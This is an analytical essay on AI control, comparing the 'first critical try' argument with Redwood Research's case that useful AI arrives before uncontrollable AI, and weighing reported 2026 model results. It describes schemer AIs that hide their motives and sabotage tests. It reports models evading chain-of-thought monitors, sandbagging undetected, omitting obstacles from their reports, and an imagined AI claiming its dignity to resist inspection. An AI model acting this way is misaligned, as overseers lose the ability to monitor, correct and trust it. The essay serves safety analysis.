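# The gap between controllable, transformatively useful AI and uncontrollable AI

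## What are the first critical try and uncontrollable AI?

AI control is an approach to AI safety that aims to prevent catastrophe even if an AI is secretly working against the people who run it. Most earlier work on this danger pursued alignment, which means giving an AI motives such that it does not try to cause a catastrophe. Control researchers instead surround the AI with safeguards, such as people and weaker programs that check its work, and ask whether the safeguards would hold if its motives turned out to be bad. They do not expect any safeguards to hold against an AI of unlimited ability. They hope that developers will build AIs that are dangerous and very useful, but still containable, before they build AIs that nothing can contain, and that the containable ones will do much of the work of making the later ones safe.

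This hope bears on an older, more pessimistic argument that humanity gets only one chance to make alignment work. If containable AIs come first, that chance may come later than it otherwise would, against a stronger AI but with better preparation. Judging whether it does requires the ideas of the first critical try and uncontrollable AI, which come from different writers with different purposes.

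### One try

In 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. MIRI's *AGI Ruin* is a later, edited version of that list. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI that can handle roughly the whole range of problems that people can.) The third item is that alignment has to work on the "first critical try" at running an AI at a dangerous level of intelligence, because a misaligned AI at that level would kill everyone and leave nobody to try again.

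Yudkowsky gives examples of the dangerous level but no measure of it. One is an AI that can design self-replicating molecular machinery and either has permission to build it or can get onto the Internet and pay somebody to do so. Another is an AI that can break out and build something smarter than itself on whatever computers it manages to hack. These examples depend on both what an AI can work out and what it has access to. The same AI might count as dangerous with a network connection and harmless without one, which leaves a little room for safeguards. Yudkowsky thinks there is very little, and his list also includes any AI that can manipulate people as if they were machinery and has any two-way channel to them.

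He does not claim that alignment is impossible. If researchers could go back four years every time an AGI destroyed the world, he thinks they would know within a century which of their ideas worked. He also doesn't require perfect alignment, and would accept an AGI that carried out some decisive engineering task with a less than fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people. He is pessimistic because researchers can't try again after an AGI destroys the world, and because they face a deadline. He expects that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to as well.

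MIRI acknowledges that researchers can gather "all sorts of information beforehand" from weaker systems whose failures kill nobody, but Yudkowsky doubts that the lessons will carry over to the critical try. Developers can safely train an AI only while its mistakes are survivable, so the good behavior they instill has to persist when conditions change and mistakes are no longer survivable. Some problems may also not show up in weak systems. His example is an AI that deliberately looks more aligned than it is in order to deceive its programmers. He reasons that if this problem is about the median in order of appearance, around half of the alignment problems of superintelligence will first appear after it. He more or less says that the "half" is based on a guess, so no conclusion should depend on it. Researchers could try to provoke the later problems early, in the laboratory, but they would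 have to foresee them all, reproduce them faithfully and find remedies that still work on the real system. The problem of an AI correctly recognizing that it could overthrow its makers seems bound to come last, because it cannot arise until the AI actually has that ability.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restate this in terms of Before and After in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before is the period in which no AI could kill everyone, and After is the period in which one, or several together, could. Researchers do all their testing Before, and the results have to hold After. Suppose you test whether your colleague Bob would be a safe dictator by making him mock dictator of a small town. He behaves well, but the townspeople are watching him and can still throw him out, so you have learned little about how he would behave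 with an army.

*Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026) argues, against a common objection, that building many AIs does not give developers many tries at the critical step towards artificial superintelligence (ASI). It draws on the history of engineering, using NASA's Mars Observer probe, launched in 1992, as an example. NASA had experience from earlier probes, vacuum chambers for testing, and essentially exact knowledge of the relevant physics. The probe flew for 330 days before NASA lost contact with it, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidizer vapors leaked past a valve, gathered in the feed lines over eleven months of weightlessness, and exploded when the engine restarted. Without the earlier experience the probe would have failed much sooner, but that experience did not give NASA a second attempt at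 the mission. The engineers had no doubt also made and fixed many mistakes along the way. Yudkowsky calls it a fallacy of composition to infer from many recoverable steps that the whole undertaking is recoverable.

This shows that a project can be one-shot despite a great deal of practice, but how likely it is to fail is a separate question. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* points out that anyone who sips from a new bottle of water is making a first critical try with respect to whether it contains a deadly poison. The drinker could not learn from the mistake, but nobody worries because the mistake is so improbable. People also sometimes get hard technical things right the first time, as with the moon landing, by practicing in settings that are similar enough and less dangerous. So the frightening part of Yudkowsky's argument is the claim that practice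 on weaker AIs will not teach enough. One can accept that there will be a critical try and reject that claim, or hold it with much less confidence than he does. Some replies posted beneath his 2026 essay reasonably take this position, since stories about space probes show that lessons can fail to transfer but don't show how much will transfer from one generation of AI to the next.

Carlsmith also defines the first critical try more precisely, as the point when safety first depends on what AIs choose to do. This happens when some AI gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that an attempt to disempower humanity would succeed. Until then, people are protected by AIs' inability to disempower them. The moment may arrive without anyone noticing. Even if humanity passes this test once, developers may later build a stronger AI that poses it again.

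### Scheming, and two defenses against it

The deceptive AI in Yudkowsky's example is what researchers now call a schemer, an AI that behaves well under training and testing in order to gain power later. Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris built their argument for control around this possibility in *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled*, published in January 2024 by Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. A schemer is a worse problem than a merely faulty AI because it works against attempts to fix it by hiding its motives, sabotaging the experiments that would expose them, and looking for holes in the safeguards. Greenblatt and Shlegeris refer to others for arguments that AIs will scheme. They argue that developers should plan for scheming because nobody knows how to make sure that a capable AI isn't doing it.

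There are two ways to prevent a scheming AI from causing a catastrophe. Alignment, as Redwood Research uses the word here, means ensuring that the AI isn't a schemer. Control means ensuring that people stay safe even if it is one, because it can't get past the safeguards. This approach is modeled on computer security. A company that takes security seriously assumes that an employee may have been bribed and limits the damage that person could do.

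The chance of a catastrophe from scheming equals the chance that the AI schemes multiplied by the chance of catastrophe if it does. Alignment work lowers the first number, and control work lowers the second. Redwood Research illustrates this with hypothetical figures. If there is a 10% chance that an AI schemes, and control reduces the chance of catastrophe from a scheming AI to 10%, the overall risk is 1%.

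Control has a large practical advantage because developers can test for it more easily than they can test an AI's motives. An honest AI and a competent schemer will both behave well in a test of their motives, so the tester learns little from good behavior. A test of control measures only what the AI is able to do. A team can play the schemer's part, look for the best available attack, and see whether the AI could carry it out against the actual safeguards. These tests can still be wrong. If a test implied a chance of catastrophe from a scheming AI below 1%, Redwood Research would put the real figure at more like 5% to 20%, because the team may have missed an attack or the AI may have hidden its capabilities.

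People in the field often blur the two ideas, for instance by calling an AI "aligned" when they mean that the whole system, including its safeguards, is safe and useful. Greenblatt and Shlegeris reasonably think this is a bad habit. If safety comes from the safeguards, someone has to maintain them, and a company that believes its AI is aligned may stop doing so.

### Three thresholds

The essay then defines three levels of capability that an AI might reach. Most of its later argument depends on the exact definitions.

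An AI is *very dangerous* if, without countermeasures, it could cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. The definition applies whether or not the AI would want to do so and whether or not anyone would let it.

An AI is *transformatively useful* if fully deploying it could substantially reduce the risk from later AIs. Redwood Research expects such an AI to do this by speeding up research and development, along with some other tasks, by a large factor, "perhaps 30x". The essay doesn't explain how it arrived at this figure, which is best read as a rough indication of scale. An AI that only made its developer thirty times faster at building stronger AIs would not meet the definition, because it would not reduce the risk from them. Greenblatt and Shlegeris have in mind work such as alignment research, finding and fixing security holes, watching for rogue AIs, and helping governments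 enforce agreements. They think AIs about as capable as top human scientists could do this work if they were cheap, fast, and run in very large numbers.

An AI is *uncontrollable* if it is so good at evading safeguards, or at sabotaging the tests of those safeguards, that controlling it is infeasible. This definition includes an AI whose safeguards would in fact hold, if its developer has no trustworthy way to find that out. An AI that is uncontrollable in this technical sense would still be safe if it were aligned, but there would be no other defense if it were not.

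An AI is *controllable* if feasible safeguards would contain it, but it is *controlled* only if its developer has put such safeguards in place and they are working. In the hands of a careless company, a controllable AI can be as dangerous as it would be if those safeguards had never been invented.

"Very dangerous" and "uncontrollable" both describe what an AI could do if it tried to cause as much harm as possible. We call an AI very dangerous based on what it could do without safeguards, and uncontrollable based on what it could do despite the best feasible safeguards. Redwood Research makes the same connection when it describes the usual tests for dangerous capabilities as a special case of control tests, the case in which the developer has no safeguards.

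### Uncontrollable by whom?

Whether an AI is uncontrollable therefore depends on both the AI and the people trying to contain it, and either can change.

The point at which AI becomes uncontrollable depends partly on how much its developer will spend on safeguards. Any AI is safe if it stays switched off, and nearly any AI is safe if people redo all its work by hand, but safeguards also have to leave the AI useful at a price the developer will pay. Redwood Research guesses that once AI assistance has made a company work twice as fast, keeping its AIs under control might take 10% of the company's resources, though it warns that such estimates are hard to make before anyone has seriously tried. A company willing to spend only a tenth of that would lose the ability to control its AI at a lower level of capability. Competition can therefore lower the threshold, because a company that is afraid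 of falling behind will spend less on safeguards.

The other factor, and the more important one in the long run, is the quality of the checkers, the people and trusted AIs that judge whether the AI's work is what it appears to be. For now, a developer can trust an AI only because it is too weak to scheme competently. When Greenblatt and Shlegeris were writing, they put OpenAI's GPT-4 in this class and relied on it heavily. They said they would have been "much more pessimistic" about control if every model smarter than its predecessor, GPT-3, had been carefully colluding against its makers. So whether a strong AI is controllable depends in part on how capable the best trusted AI is. The threshold would rise if someone found a reliable way to show that a more capable model is not scheming, since that model could then join the checkers, and it would fall if scheming appeared in weaker models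 than expected.

The checkers can also fall behind on one kind of task well before they fall behind in general. Redwood Research imagines a general-purpose AI that has also learned, from large amounts of data, to write down the structure of a new protein in one go, with no intermediate steps that a person could follow. The first proteins work well, but a team of experts might spend months studying whether they are safe to use widely and still not know how the design works. Greenblatt and Shlegeris concede that control cannot resolve such a case unless the developer makes the AI work in a more legible way. Alternatively, the developer can keep that knowledge out of the general-purpose AI and let it use a separate protein program, as a human biologist would.

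As AIs grow more capable, problems of this kind become general. People do not get much smarter, and trusted AIs stay weak because their weakness is the reason for trusting them, so at some point the AI being checked is too far ahead of its checkers. In the essay, Greenblatt and Shlegeris write that the approach "won't work for arbitrarily powerful AIs" and that developers will eventually need methods that keep working as AIs improve, of which alignment is the most obvious. They leave open the possibility that some clever form of control could scale without limit, but they think it exceedingly unlikely.

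They and Yudkowsky agree on this point. MIRI's list also includes the remark that confining an AI "can only work on relatively weak AGIs". He and they disagree about whether an AI weak enough to confine could be strong enough to matter. Yudkowsky says that no such AI exists, while they say that one probably does, mainly because the research they want done doesn't require wildly superhuman skill at anything dangerous.

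### The gap and the window

The three thresholds can be pictured as points on a single line of increasing AI capability. The uncontrollable threshold can't sensibly come before the very dangerous one, because an AI that can defeat the best feasible safeguards could also do great harm if there were none. There could be exceptions, such as an AI that escapes its laboratory and then can't do much. The definitions don't settle where the transformatively useful threshold falls, but Redwood Research expects it to be at or beyond the very dangerous threshold and before the uncontrollable one.

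If that is correct, the first transformatively useful AI comes before the first uncontrollable one on the line, and the stretch between them is the gap. AIs in the gap can do the work that advocates of control want from them, and a developer who tries hard enough can contain them. If AIs instead become uncontrollable before they become transformatively useful, there is no gap, and the strategy has no such AIs to use.

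In *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith describes a very similar region, which he calls a "sweet spot", where AIs are capable enough to improve safety radically but the countermeasures leave them no option to disempower humanity. He links it to Greenblatt and Shlegeris's strategy, though he isn't sure they would endorse his way of putting it. The sweet spot ends when the countermeasures people have actually taken stop being enough, whereas the gap lasts until even the best feasible ones wouldn't be, so a careless developer can leave the sweet spot while still well inside the gap.

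A single line is a simplification, because AIs are good at some things and poor at others. An AI that was brilliant at breaking into computers but mediocre at research might reach the uncontrollable level without ever having been very useful. A critic commenting on Carlsmith's essay called the one-dimensional picture an obvious oversimplification, but a reasonable one in a toy model as long as everyone remembers it is a toy. That seems a fair way to treat it here.

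The gap is a range of capability, so one cannot measure it in months. The time that it takes to cross the gap is a separate quantity, the window. If capability rose at a steady pace, the relation would be the familiar one between distance and speed:

window = gap ÷ rate of progress

If the pace varies, the window is the total time spent crossing each part of the gap. Better safeguards lengthen the window by raising the capability level at which AI becomes uncontrollable, which widens the gap, while slower development lengthens the window without changing the gap. A wide gap may still give people very little time, particularly if developers use their newly useful AIs to build stronger ones, because progress is then fastest in the part of development where they would like more time. Redwood Research thinks it reasonably likely that the window would be too short, say six months or a year, if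 developers went as fast as they could, and plausible that it could last at least several years if they held off from building uncontrollable AI.

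## Why expect useful AI to arrive before uncontrollable AI?

In their 2024 essay, Greenblatt and Shlegeris argue that AI will become transformatively useful before it becomes uncontrollable. They say that the skills that make an AI useful will also make it dangerous, so developers will need control. But they also say that the first useful AIs will probably not be far beyond human experts at the few skills that defeat safeguards, and that an AI without such skills will have trouble getting past a careful developer. When they wrote, GPT-4 was among the best models, and they had little direct evidence. More evidence is available now, but it tests some of their claims much better than others.

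### Useful work takes dangerous skills

Greenblatt and Shlegeris start from a list of jobs they want AIs to speed up, taken mostly from Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI strategy. The list includes alignment research, security work, advising governments on where the next dangers will come from, and filling economic niches that a rogue AI could otherwise use to gain money and influence.

An AI that could drastically speed up all of this work would need broad knowledge, an understanding of its own situation, and the ability to make complicated plans, write software, reason about research and communicate well. Redwood Research judges this work to be about as hard as surviving and spreading as an independent agent while quickly gaining power, so an AI that can do the work can probably do that too if nothing stops it.

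This comparison is informal, and a narrow program such as a protein predictor can be useful without most of these skills. But it is hard to imagine an AI that greatly speeds up alignment research and lacks them. A mistake here would not weaken the case for safety, because a useful AI that isn't dangerous doesn't need to be contained.

### Which superhuman skills defeat control?

A dangerous AI might still be containable if its checkers can follow what it does. The worry is an AI too skilled at something for them to follow. When the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, its 37th move in one game surprised human experts. The move did no harm, and Greenblatt and Shlegeris point out that superhuman skill is harmless in most fields. They name hacking, persuasion, and the manipulation of scientific results or conceptual arguments as the main exceptions.

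They call an AI's skill "qualitatively wildly superhuman" only if a team of people, with good tools and perhaps months to spend, still could not work out how its output works, or could not have produced the output themselves. The worst case is output that looks ordinary, such as a piece of code, because nobody would think to study it for months. Speed alone doesn't count, and neither does a brilliant result from a long search if people can check each step.

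An AI this skilled at hacking, persuasion or research would defeat both the safeguards and the tests of those safeguards. Checkers could not tell whether its outputs were safe, and the red team, which plays the part of a scheming AI, could not find out what a real one could do.

Redwood Research argues that the first transformatively useful AIs won't be wildly superhuman at everything. If cheap, fast AIs at the level of top human scientists would be transformatively useful, then an AI that was wildly superhuman at everything would have had weaker predecessors that were already useful. This holds only if ability rises in fairly small steps. If a single training run took a developer from a mediocre AI to a wildly superhuman one, there would be no useful predecessor.

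An AI might instead be brilliant at hacking and ordinary at other tasks. A developer could make such an AI on purpose, but the jobs on Karnofsky's list don't seem to require one. A developer could also make one by accident. For example, if the only large body of text available for training were chat logs of people trying to extort and manipulate each other, an AI that learned enough from them to be useful would probably also be very good at extortion.

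Greenblatt and Shlegeris expect skill in each dangerous field to rise roughly in step with general ability, unless developers train AIs much more on that field than on the work they want done. Across broad tasks such as programming, writing essays and doing research, the language models of the time had strengths and weaknesses not wildly different from a person's. They also see perhaps a 30–40% chance that early useful AIs will get much of their ability by imitating human thinking, which would keep their strengths and weaknesses roughly human. They concede that they are generalizing from few data points and list this among their main uncertainties about control.

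The exception for special training is broader than it looks. Programming is one of the most valuable things an AI can do, and it is close to hacking, so a developer who means only to train a useful skill can end up heavily training a dangerous one. Greenblatt and Shlegeris of Redwood Research considered an extreme version of this worry, in which an AI that has read all the world's code knows where the undiscovered flaws are. They were not persuaded, and added that a developer could probably afford to write new software that most of its AIs had never read. New software would not protect against flaws in the hardware.

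A similar objection is that language models might become far better than humans at persuasion before they are any good at science, because they learn from a vast record of people talking to each other. Greenblatt and Shlegeris take this seriously, but reply that evolution has probably done more to make people resist persuasion than to make them good at modern science. They added that the best models did not seem especially persuasive compared with their ability at science. That was an impression of models from early 2024, so it is weak evidence about the much stronger models that have replaced them.

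An AI might also do damage without wildly superhuman persuasion. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, raised this in a 2024 dialogue with Greenblatt, *How useful is “AI Control” as a framing on AI X-Risk?* He imagines an AI that argues, whenever anyone trains or inspects it, that they are violating its privacy or dignity. Some of the staff would believe it, and the resulting dispute could seriously hamper safety work. Greenblatt agrees that an AI might manage this fairly easily in a company that took no precautions. He thinks it would be much harder in a company that watched for it, at least for an AI with roughly human powers of persuasion. His answer is sensible, but it relies more on the company's vigilance than on the AI's limits.

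### A step that rests on judgment

Greenblatt and Shlegeris think that if the first useful AI is not wildly superhuman at anything dangerous, it won't be able to beat all the safeguards its developer can practically use. They admit that this belief "is harder for us to succinctly justify". Every technique they have considered fails under some conditions. They are optimistic because they have thought through many cases and found, each time, that an AI would struggle to get around all the techniques at once while still doing useful work.

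To convey some of this intuition, they describe the situation from the AI's side. It has little reliable information, little time to think and no chance to practice, and if people catch it doing something egregious, it may have to try to seize power immediately. They remark that the AI, too, might then face a "first critical try". Yudkowsky's concern that people building AI can't learn from a fatal mistake therefore also applies to an AI planning a coup.

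Greenblatt and Shlegeris compare an AI developer to Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange that holds enormous sums and that many people would like to rob. Coinbase's security team protects the money by constantly looking for weaknesses a thief would exploit. Unlike thieves, an AI under control mostly can't try again after a failure, but they still think the AI developer probably has the harder job overall.

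Readers can't check the survey of cases behind this claim because most of it isn't written down. The claim also applies only to careful developers. Its proponents note that control would already be considerably harder if an AI's actions were merely "quite hard to understand", so the difficulty would build before AI reaches the level they call wildly superhuman.

### Would an AI work as well for us as for itself?

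Habryka calls another objection his most important. Language models learn by predicting the next word in a text, and they are vastly better at this than any person, yet nobody can use most of that ability for other purposes. He thinks there is a decent chance that a future AI will similarly have far more competence at pursuing its own goals than people can use for theirs.

An AI that holds back on useful work but not on trying to escape could reverse the order of the thresholds, even if the safeguards were excellent. Developers would have to keep building stronger AIs until the work was good enough, and by then the AIs might be too capable to contain.

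Greenblatt replies that what developers can elicit from an AI should be compared with what the AI can elicit from itself. Current systems can't elicit all of their own abilities either, so an ability that developers can't elicit may also be unavailable to the AI. He concedes that the problem could still be "pretty bad", especially for wildly superhuman abilities.

Much of the rest of the dialogue is about whether training can make an unwilling AI do good work. Habryka doubts that later adjustments can change how an AI thinks, because its first, broad phase of training uses more than a thousand times as much data as any of them. An AI about as clever as a person would know that it was in training and could deliberately do badly at long tasks, so that training never improved it.

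Greenblatt answers that nobody needs to change how the AI thinks, because it already understands what people want from it. Training only has to direct its existing skills toward a different goal. He guesses that this takes something more like 32 bits of information than 1,000. Each bit halves the number of possibilities, so 32 bits are enough to pick out one in 2³², or about 4.3 billion. Finding a good change by altering the AI at random would take about that many attempts, while 1,000 bits would take about 2¹⁰⁰⁰, too many for any search. Training is much better than random search because each mistake the developer corrects gives some information about which way to change the AI. Greenblatt thinks developers could quite easily get 32 bits from correcting an AI that constantly did badly.

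Habryka accepts that 32 such bits may exist somewhere in the AI but doubts that the training signal would reach them. When he imagines himself in the AI's position, with hours to think in private, he can't see how training would force him to cooperate. Greenblatt thinks that training on around 10,000 examples of the task has about a 70% chance of basically working, even on a scheming AI that reasons at length in a way nobody can read. They could not find the source of their disagreement.

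The parity argument is a good reason to doubt that an AI has vast skill that only it can use. It is less effective against the concern that an AI may be unwilling to help. An AI that wants to escape will try hard to do so, but it will try hard at alignment research only if training has made it. Greenblatt's estimate implies a 30% chance that training fails in the hard case, which is high for a step the whole strategy needs. He is more hopeful overall because the hard case may never arise.

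Habryka also suspects that control would train AIs to evade it. If developers catch an AI misbehaving and train it not to, the AI may learn to misbehave more cleverly. Redwood Research's argument makes an exception for AIs with special training in a dangerous field, and this would be such training. Greenblatt doubts that it matters much, because developers can choose not to train the AI on the attempts they catch, but he agrees that an AI well practiced at evading control would substantially reduce the margin of safety.

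### Training methods and unreadable reasoning

All these forecasts assume that future AIs will resemble present ones in the relevant ways. Habryka expects large changes. Developers might switch to AIs that keep learning while they work, or find a way to use a billion times more computation on a single attempt at a task. He thinks either change would make it very hard to predict whether the best AIs can be controlled.

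Greenblatt calls this a serious concern. He thinks there are general reasons to expect control to be roughly possible unless AI's mix of abilities turns out to be unlucky. In one unlucky case, the best controllable AI works by searching through many options, and letting it search for longer makes it uncontrollable. There would still be a gap, but anyone with enough computing power could cross it without a new discovery.

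Greenblatt and Shlegeris worry most about a shift to AI reasoning that people can't read. The language models of 2024 did hard, many-step work by writing out their steps in ordinary language, known as a chain of thought. Greenblatt and Shlegeris guess that GPT-4 could do the equivalent of perhaps a few seconds of human thinking between one written word and the next, so an AI planning something complicated would have had to do it in writing, where people could see it. Future AIs may instead reason at length in internal numbers, which researchers sometimes call "neuralese". That would make it harder to notice a plot, to be sure that human testers could devise better attacks than the AI could, and to measure the AI's abilities.

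They call this one of the main reasons that early useful AIs might turn out to be uncontrollable. They roughly estimate that a transformatively useful AI might need unreadable reasoning equivalent to several months of a person's thought, but probably not much more, and that it could keep each project's thinking separate. They think control could work at three months if the AI responds well to training, but would not expect it to work at a thousand years. On their guess, then, transformatively useful AIs would be controllable, but nobody knows at what point between three months and a thousand years control would stop working. Habryka and Greenblatt could not agree on whether the AI would respond well to training.

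### Hacking in 2026

Since then, AIs have become much better at hacking. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. It was the first model OpenAI had rated Critical, and the announcement came seven months after the company released the first model it treated as "High". A model counts as Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

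Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known security flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public only recently. Astra did far better on the second test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In assessments led by human experts, it broke out of a well-defended web browser and gained full control of a well-defended operating system, starting from an ordinary user's account.

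This doesn't meet Redwood Research's test for wildly superhuman skill, which concerns what a team of people could not do or understand even with months to spare. The Critical level concerns what a model can do without help. Teams of human specialists also find flaws like these, and OpenAI is reporting the two new ones to the software's maintainers, who can presumably understand and fix them. OpenAI released Astra because it judged its safeguards good enough.

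Astra's results make the 2024 forecast look less secure. Greenblatt and Shlegeris doubted that a model with human-level programming skill would automatically notice unknown flaws when reading code. Astra got its results by actively working with tools, so they don't refute that. But a developer now has to contain an AI that can attack well-defended software unaided, and the containment itself depends on software. OpenAI reaches a similar conclusion and requires safeguards against unauthorized actions by the model during development as well as after release.

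### Reasoning that tells the checkers less

The *Safety overview* (2026) that OpenAI published with Astra two days later contains the most troubling evidence for the argument. Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. It had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to put anything incriminating there. When testers told it to evade OpenAI's monitors on sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. It could also deliberately do badly on a test of its abilities without being detected.

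OpenAI stresses that these results mostly come from tests in which people told the model to evade monitoring. Without such instructions, Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor. That is encouraging about its motives, but control has to work whatever a model's motives are, so the instructed tests are the relevant ones here.

More reassuringly, OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides one train of thought inside apparently unrelated text, and infers that the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need less reasoning. Astra seems able to leave small things out of its chain of thought, but perhaps not yet large ones. This is close to the condition that Greenblatt and Shlegeris said they needed, which was that an AI could not use its chain of thought to do a lot of extra reasoning on another subject without anyone noticing. They did not require the chain of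 thought to reveal everything.

The trend continued with GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's findings that it was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests and showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested. Both new models were also more likely to omit known obstacles from reports on their work. Mowshowitz expects chain-of-thought monitoring to soon have little value in the cases that matter, though he agrees that, for now, monitors with access to both the reasoning and the actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

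Deliberate failure in tests matters more, because an AI also counts as uncontrollable if its developer can't trust the tests of its safeguards. If an AI can underperform undetected, those tests may underestimate its abilities. One model did this on request in one set of tests. That doesn't show that evaluation is infeasible, and testers can estimate an ability without the AI's cooperation, for instance by extrapolating from smaller models. But this result comes closer than any other from 2026 to what Redwood Research said would end control.

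### How near is a thirtyfold speedup?

Redwood Research's rough threshold for transformatively useful AI is a thirtyfold speedup. In September, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), is a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. People still set the priorities and judged the results, and the agents rarely did high-level planning. OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

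The company gave more detail in November, in OpenAI's *Research acceleration*. It estimated how often its agents finish a research task with no human help:

| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. Some of the improvement may not be real. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial…* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they give the agents.

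A little arithmetic shows how far this is from thirtyfold. If AIs take over a share *p* of a project and do it instantly, while people do the rest at their old pace, the project goes faster by a factor of

speedup = 1 ÷ (1 − *p*)

With *p* at 46%, the factor is about 1.9. To reach 30, *p* would have to be about 97%. This is only an illustration, because the 46% is a success rate on tasks of one length, not a share of all research. But it explains why a developer can automate a great deal and still be waiting for people. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI has also raised the concern that tasks that are hard to automate could come to hold everything else back.

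OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's staff or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If six people with agents are worth ten without them, each is doing the work of about 1.7 people. This is a rough estimate, because the trade was hypothetical and output isn't really proportional to headcount, but researchers who believed that the agents made them thirty times as productive would presumably have offered more.

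Other figures are weaker evidence, though they sound more impressive. The median researcher's use of agents came to $2,400 a day at list prices in October, up 62% in a month. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* rightly cautions that more activity does not establish faster scientific progress, and adds that work can look finished but contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

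The agents may be starting to contribute ideas as well as labor. OpenAI's researchers credited people with all the core ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra. Infobae reports that researchers who worked on the first phase of training GPT-6.2 Astra said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and that one credited it with key insights. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long. In an internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to working with both a mid-career human engineer and a model from 2024. Still, giving every researcher an excellent assistant would fall far short of a thirtyfold speedup.

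### Are dangerous skills running ahead?

OpenAI's own scale suggests that AI may be further along in hacking than in helping to build better AI. According to the company's findings as Mowshowitz quotes them, GPT-6.2 Astra is Critical in cybersecurity but only High in "AI Self-Improvement". But OpenAI defined the levels separately for each kind of risk, so Critical in one may not be as far along as Critical in another. Hacking ability is also useful as well as dangerous, because an AI that finds flaws for an attacker can find them for the people who fix them, and better security is one of the jobs on Karnofsky's list.

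The 2024 argument expects useful AI to be very dangerous, so dangerous skills arriving early would not in itself contradict it. The argument depends on whether AI becomes useful enough before it becomes uncontrollable, and neither kind of measurement shows how close AI is to either threshold.

OpenAI's figures cover research at a company whose main product is more capable AI, and faster progress at making AI more capable doesn't count towards the threshold for useful AI. OpenAI also reports that documented work on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, but that figure measures weeks of human effort, which grew because the company hired people and moved others onto this work. It doesn't show how much the agents speed the work up. A speedup well short of thirtyfold might be enough if developers used it well.

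On the dangerous side, the Critical level describes what a model can do to outside targets, so a model could reach it and still be containable by a developer who isolated it well and checked its work. OpenAI's monitoring tests are more relevant, but they test one company's monitors, which may not be the best anyone could feasibly build. Evading a monitor on one task also falls far short of causing a catastrophe.

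The agents are becoming more useful, though this evidence suggests they still have a long way to go. Their written reasoning, which was one of the main things that made the models of 2024 seem containable, is becoming a less reliable guide to what they are doing. Useful AI could still arrive before uncontrollable AI, as Redwood Research predicted, but that now depends more on developers finding other ways to check their AIs before the useful ones arrive.

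## Where does the critical try fall once safeguards are counted?

If Redwood Research is right about the order of the thresholds, developers will for a time be running AIs that could kill everyone without safeguards in place. Whether humanity will by then have faced its first critical try depends on which point in AI development counts as critical. There are at least four candidates, and some disagreements about control arise because people have picked different ones.

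### Four places to put it

The earliest candidate for the critical try is the first very dangerous AI, meaning the first that could cause an existential catastrophe if nobody took countermeasures. A later candidate is the first AI that could cause a catastrophe despite its developer's actual safeguards. An even later one is the first uncontrollable AI, which no feasible safeguards would contain. The last two may be the same model if the developer's safeguards are already as good as is feasible.

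The remaining candidate is a decision rather than a level of capability. At some point a developer stops relying on its safeguards and starts relying on the AI's motives. Redwood Research wants companies to keep control in place until they have "an extremely solid argument for alignment". It would strongly prefer that they keep both control and alignment, but allows that a company facing great danger from delay might have to make do with one. A developer can also make this decision too early, when its safeguards could still have contained the AI, or too late, when the AI can already beat them.

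An example with invented numbers shows how far apart these points can be. Suppose a developer builds five models in turn, and a single number can express how strong an attack each could make if it tried: 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. Without special safeguards, the world's ordinary defenses would stop any attack up to 20. Weak safeguards raise that limit to 40, strong ones to 60, and the best feasible ones to 80.

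| What makes the try critical | Strong safeguards (60) | Weak safeguards (40) |
|---|---|---|
| The AI could cause a catastrophe if unguarded | Model 2 | Model 2 |
| The AI could cause one despite the safeguards in place | Model 4 | Model 3 |
| No feasible safeguards could contain the AI | Model 5 | Model 5 |
| The developer starts relying on the AI's motives | Model 4 | Model 5 |

The last row depends on what the developers believe. The developer with strong safeguards knows the limit of those safeguards, and won't run Model 4 until it has a good argument that the model is aligned. The developer with weak safeguards thinks its safeguards are the best available, so it sees no need for such an argument before Model 5. It runs Models 3 and 4 believing that control protects it, but only the models' motives protect it.

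An alignment failure first becomes irrecoverable when a misaligned AI could beat the safeguards it faces. This critical try comes at Model 3 with weak safeguards and at Model 4 with strong ones, so stronger safeguards postpone it by one model. No safeguards could postpone it past Model 5. If the two columns describe rival companies in the same world, humanity's first critical try comes when the less careful company runs its Model 3, however well the other company guards its own.

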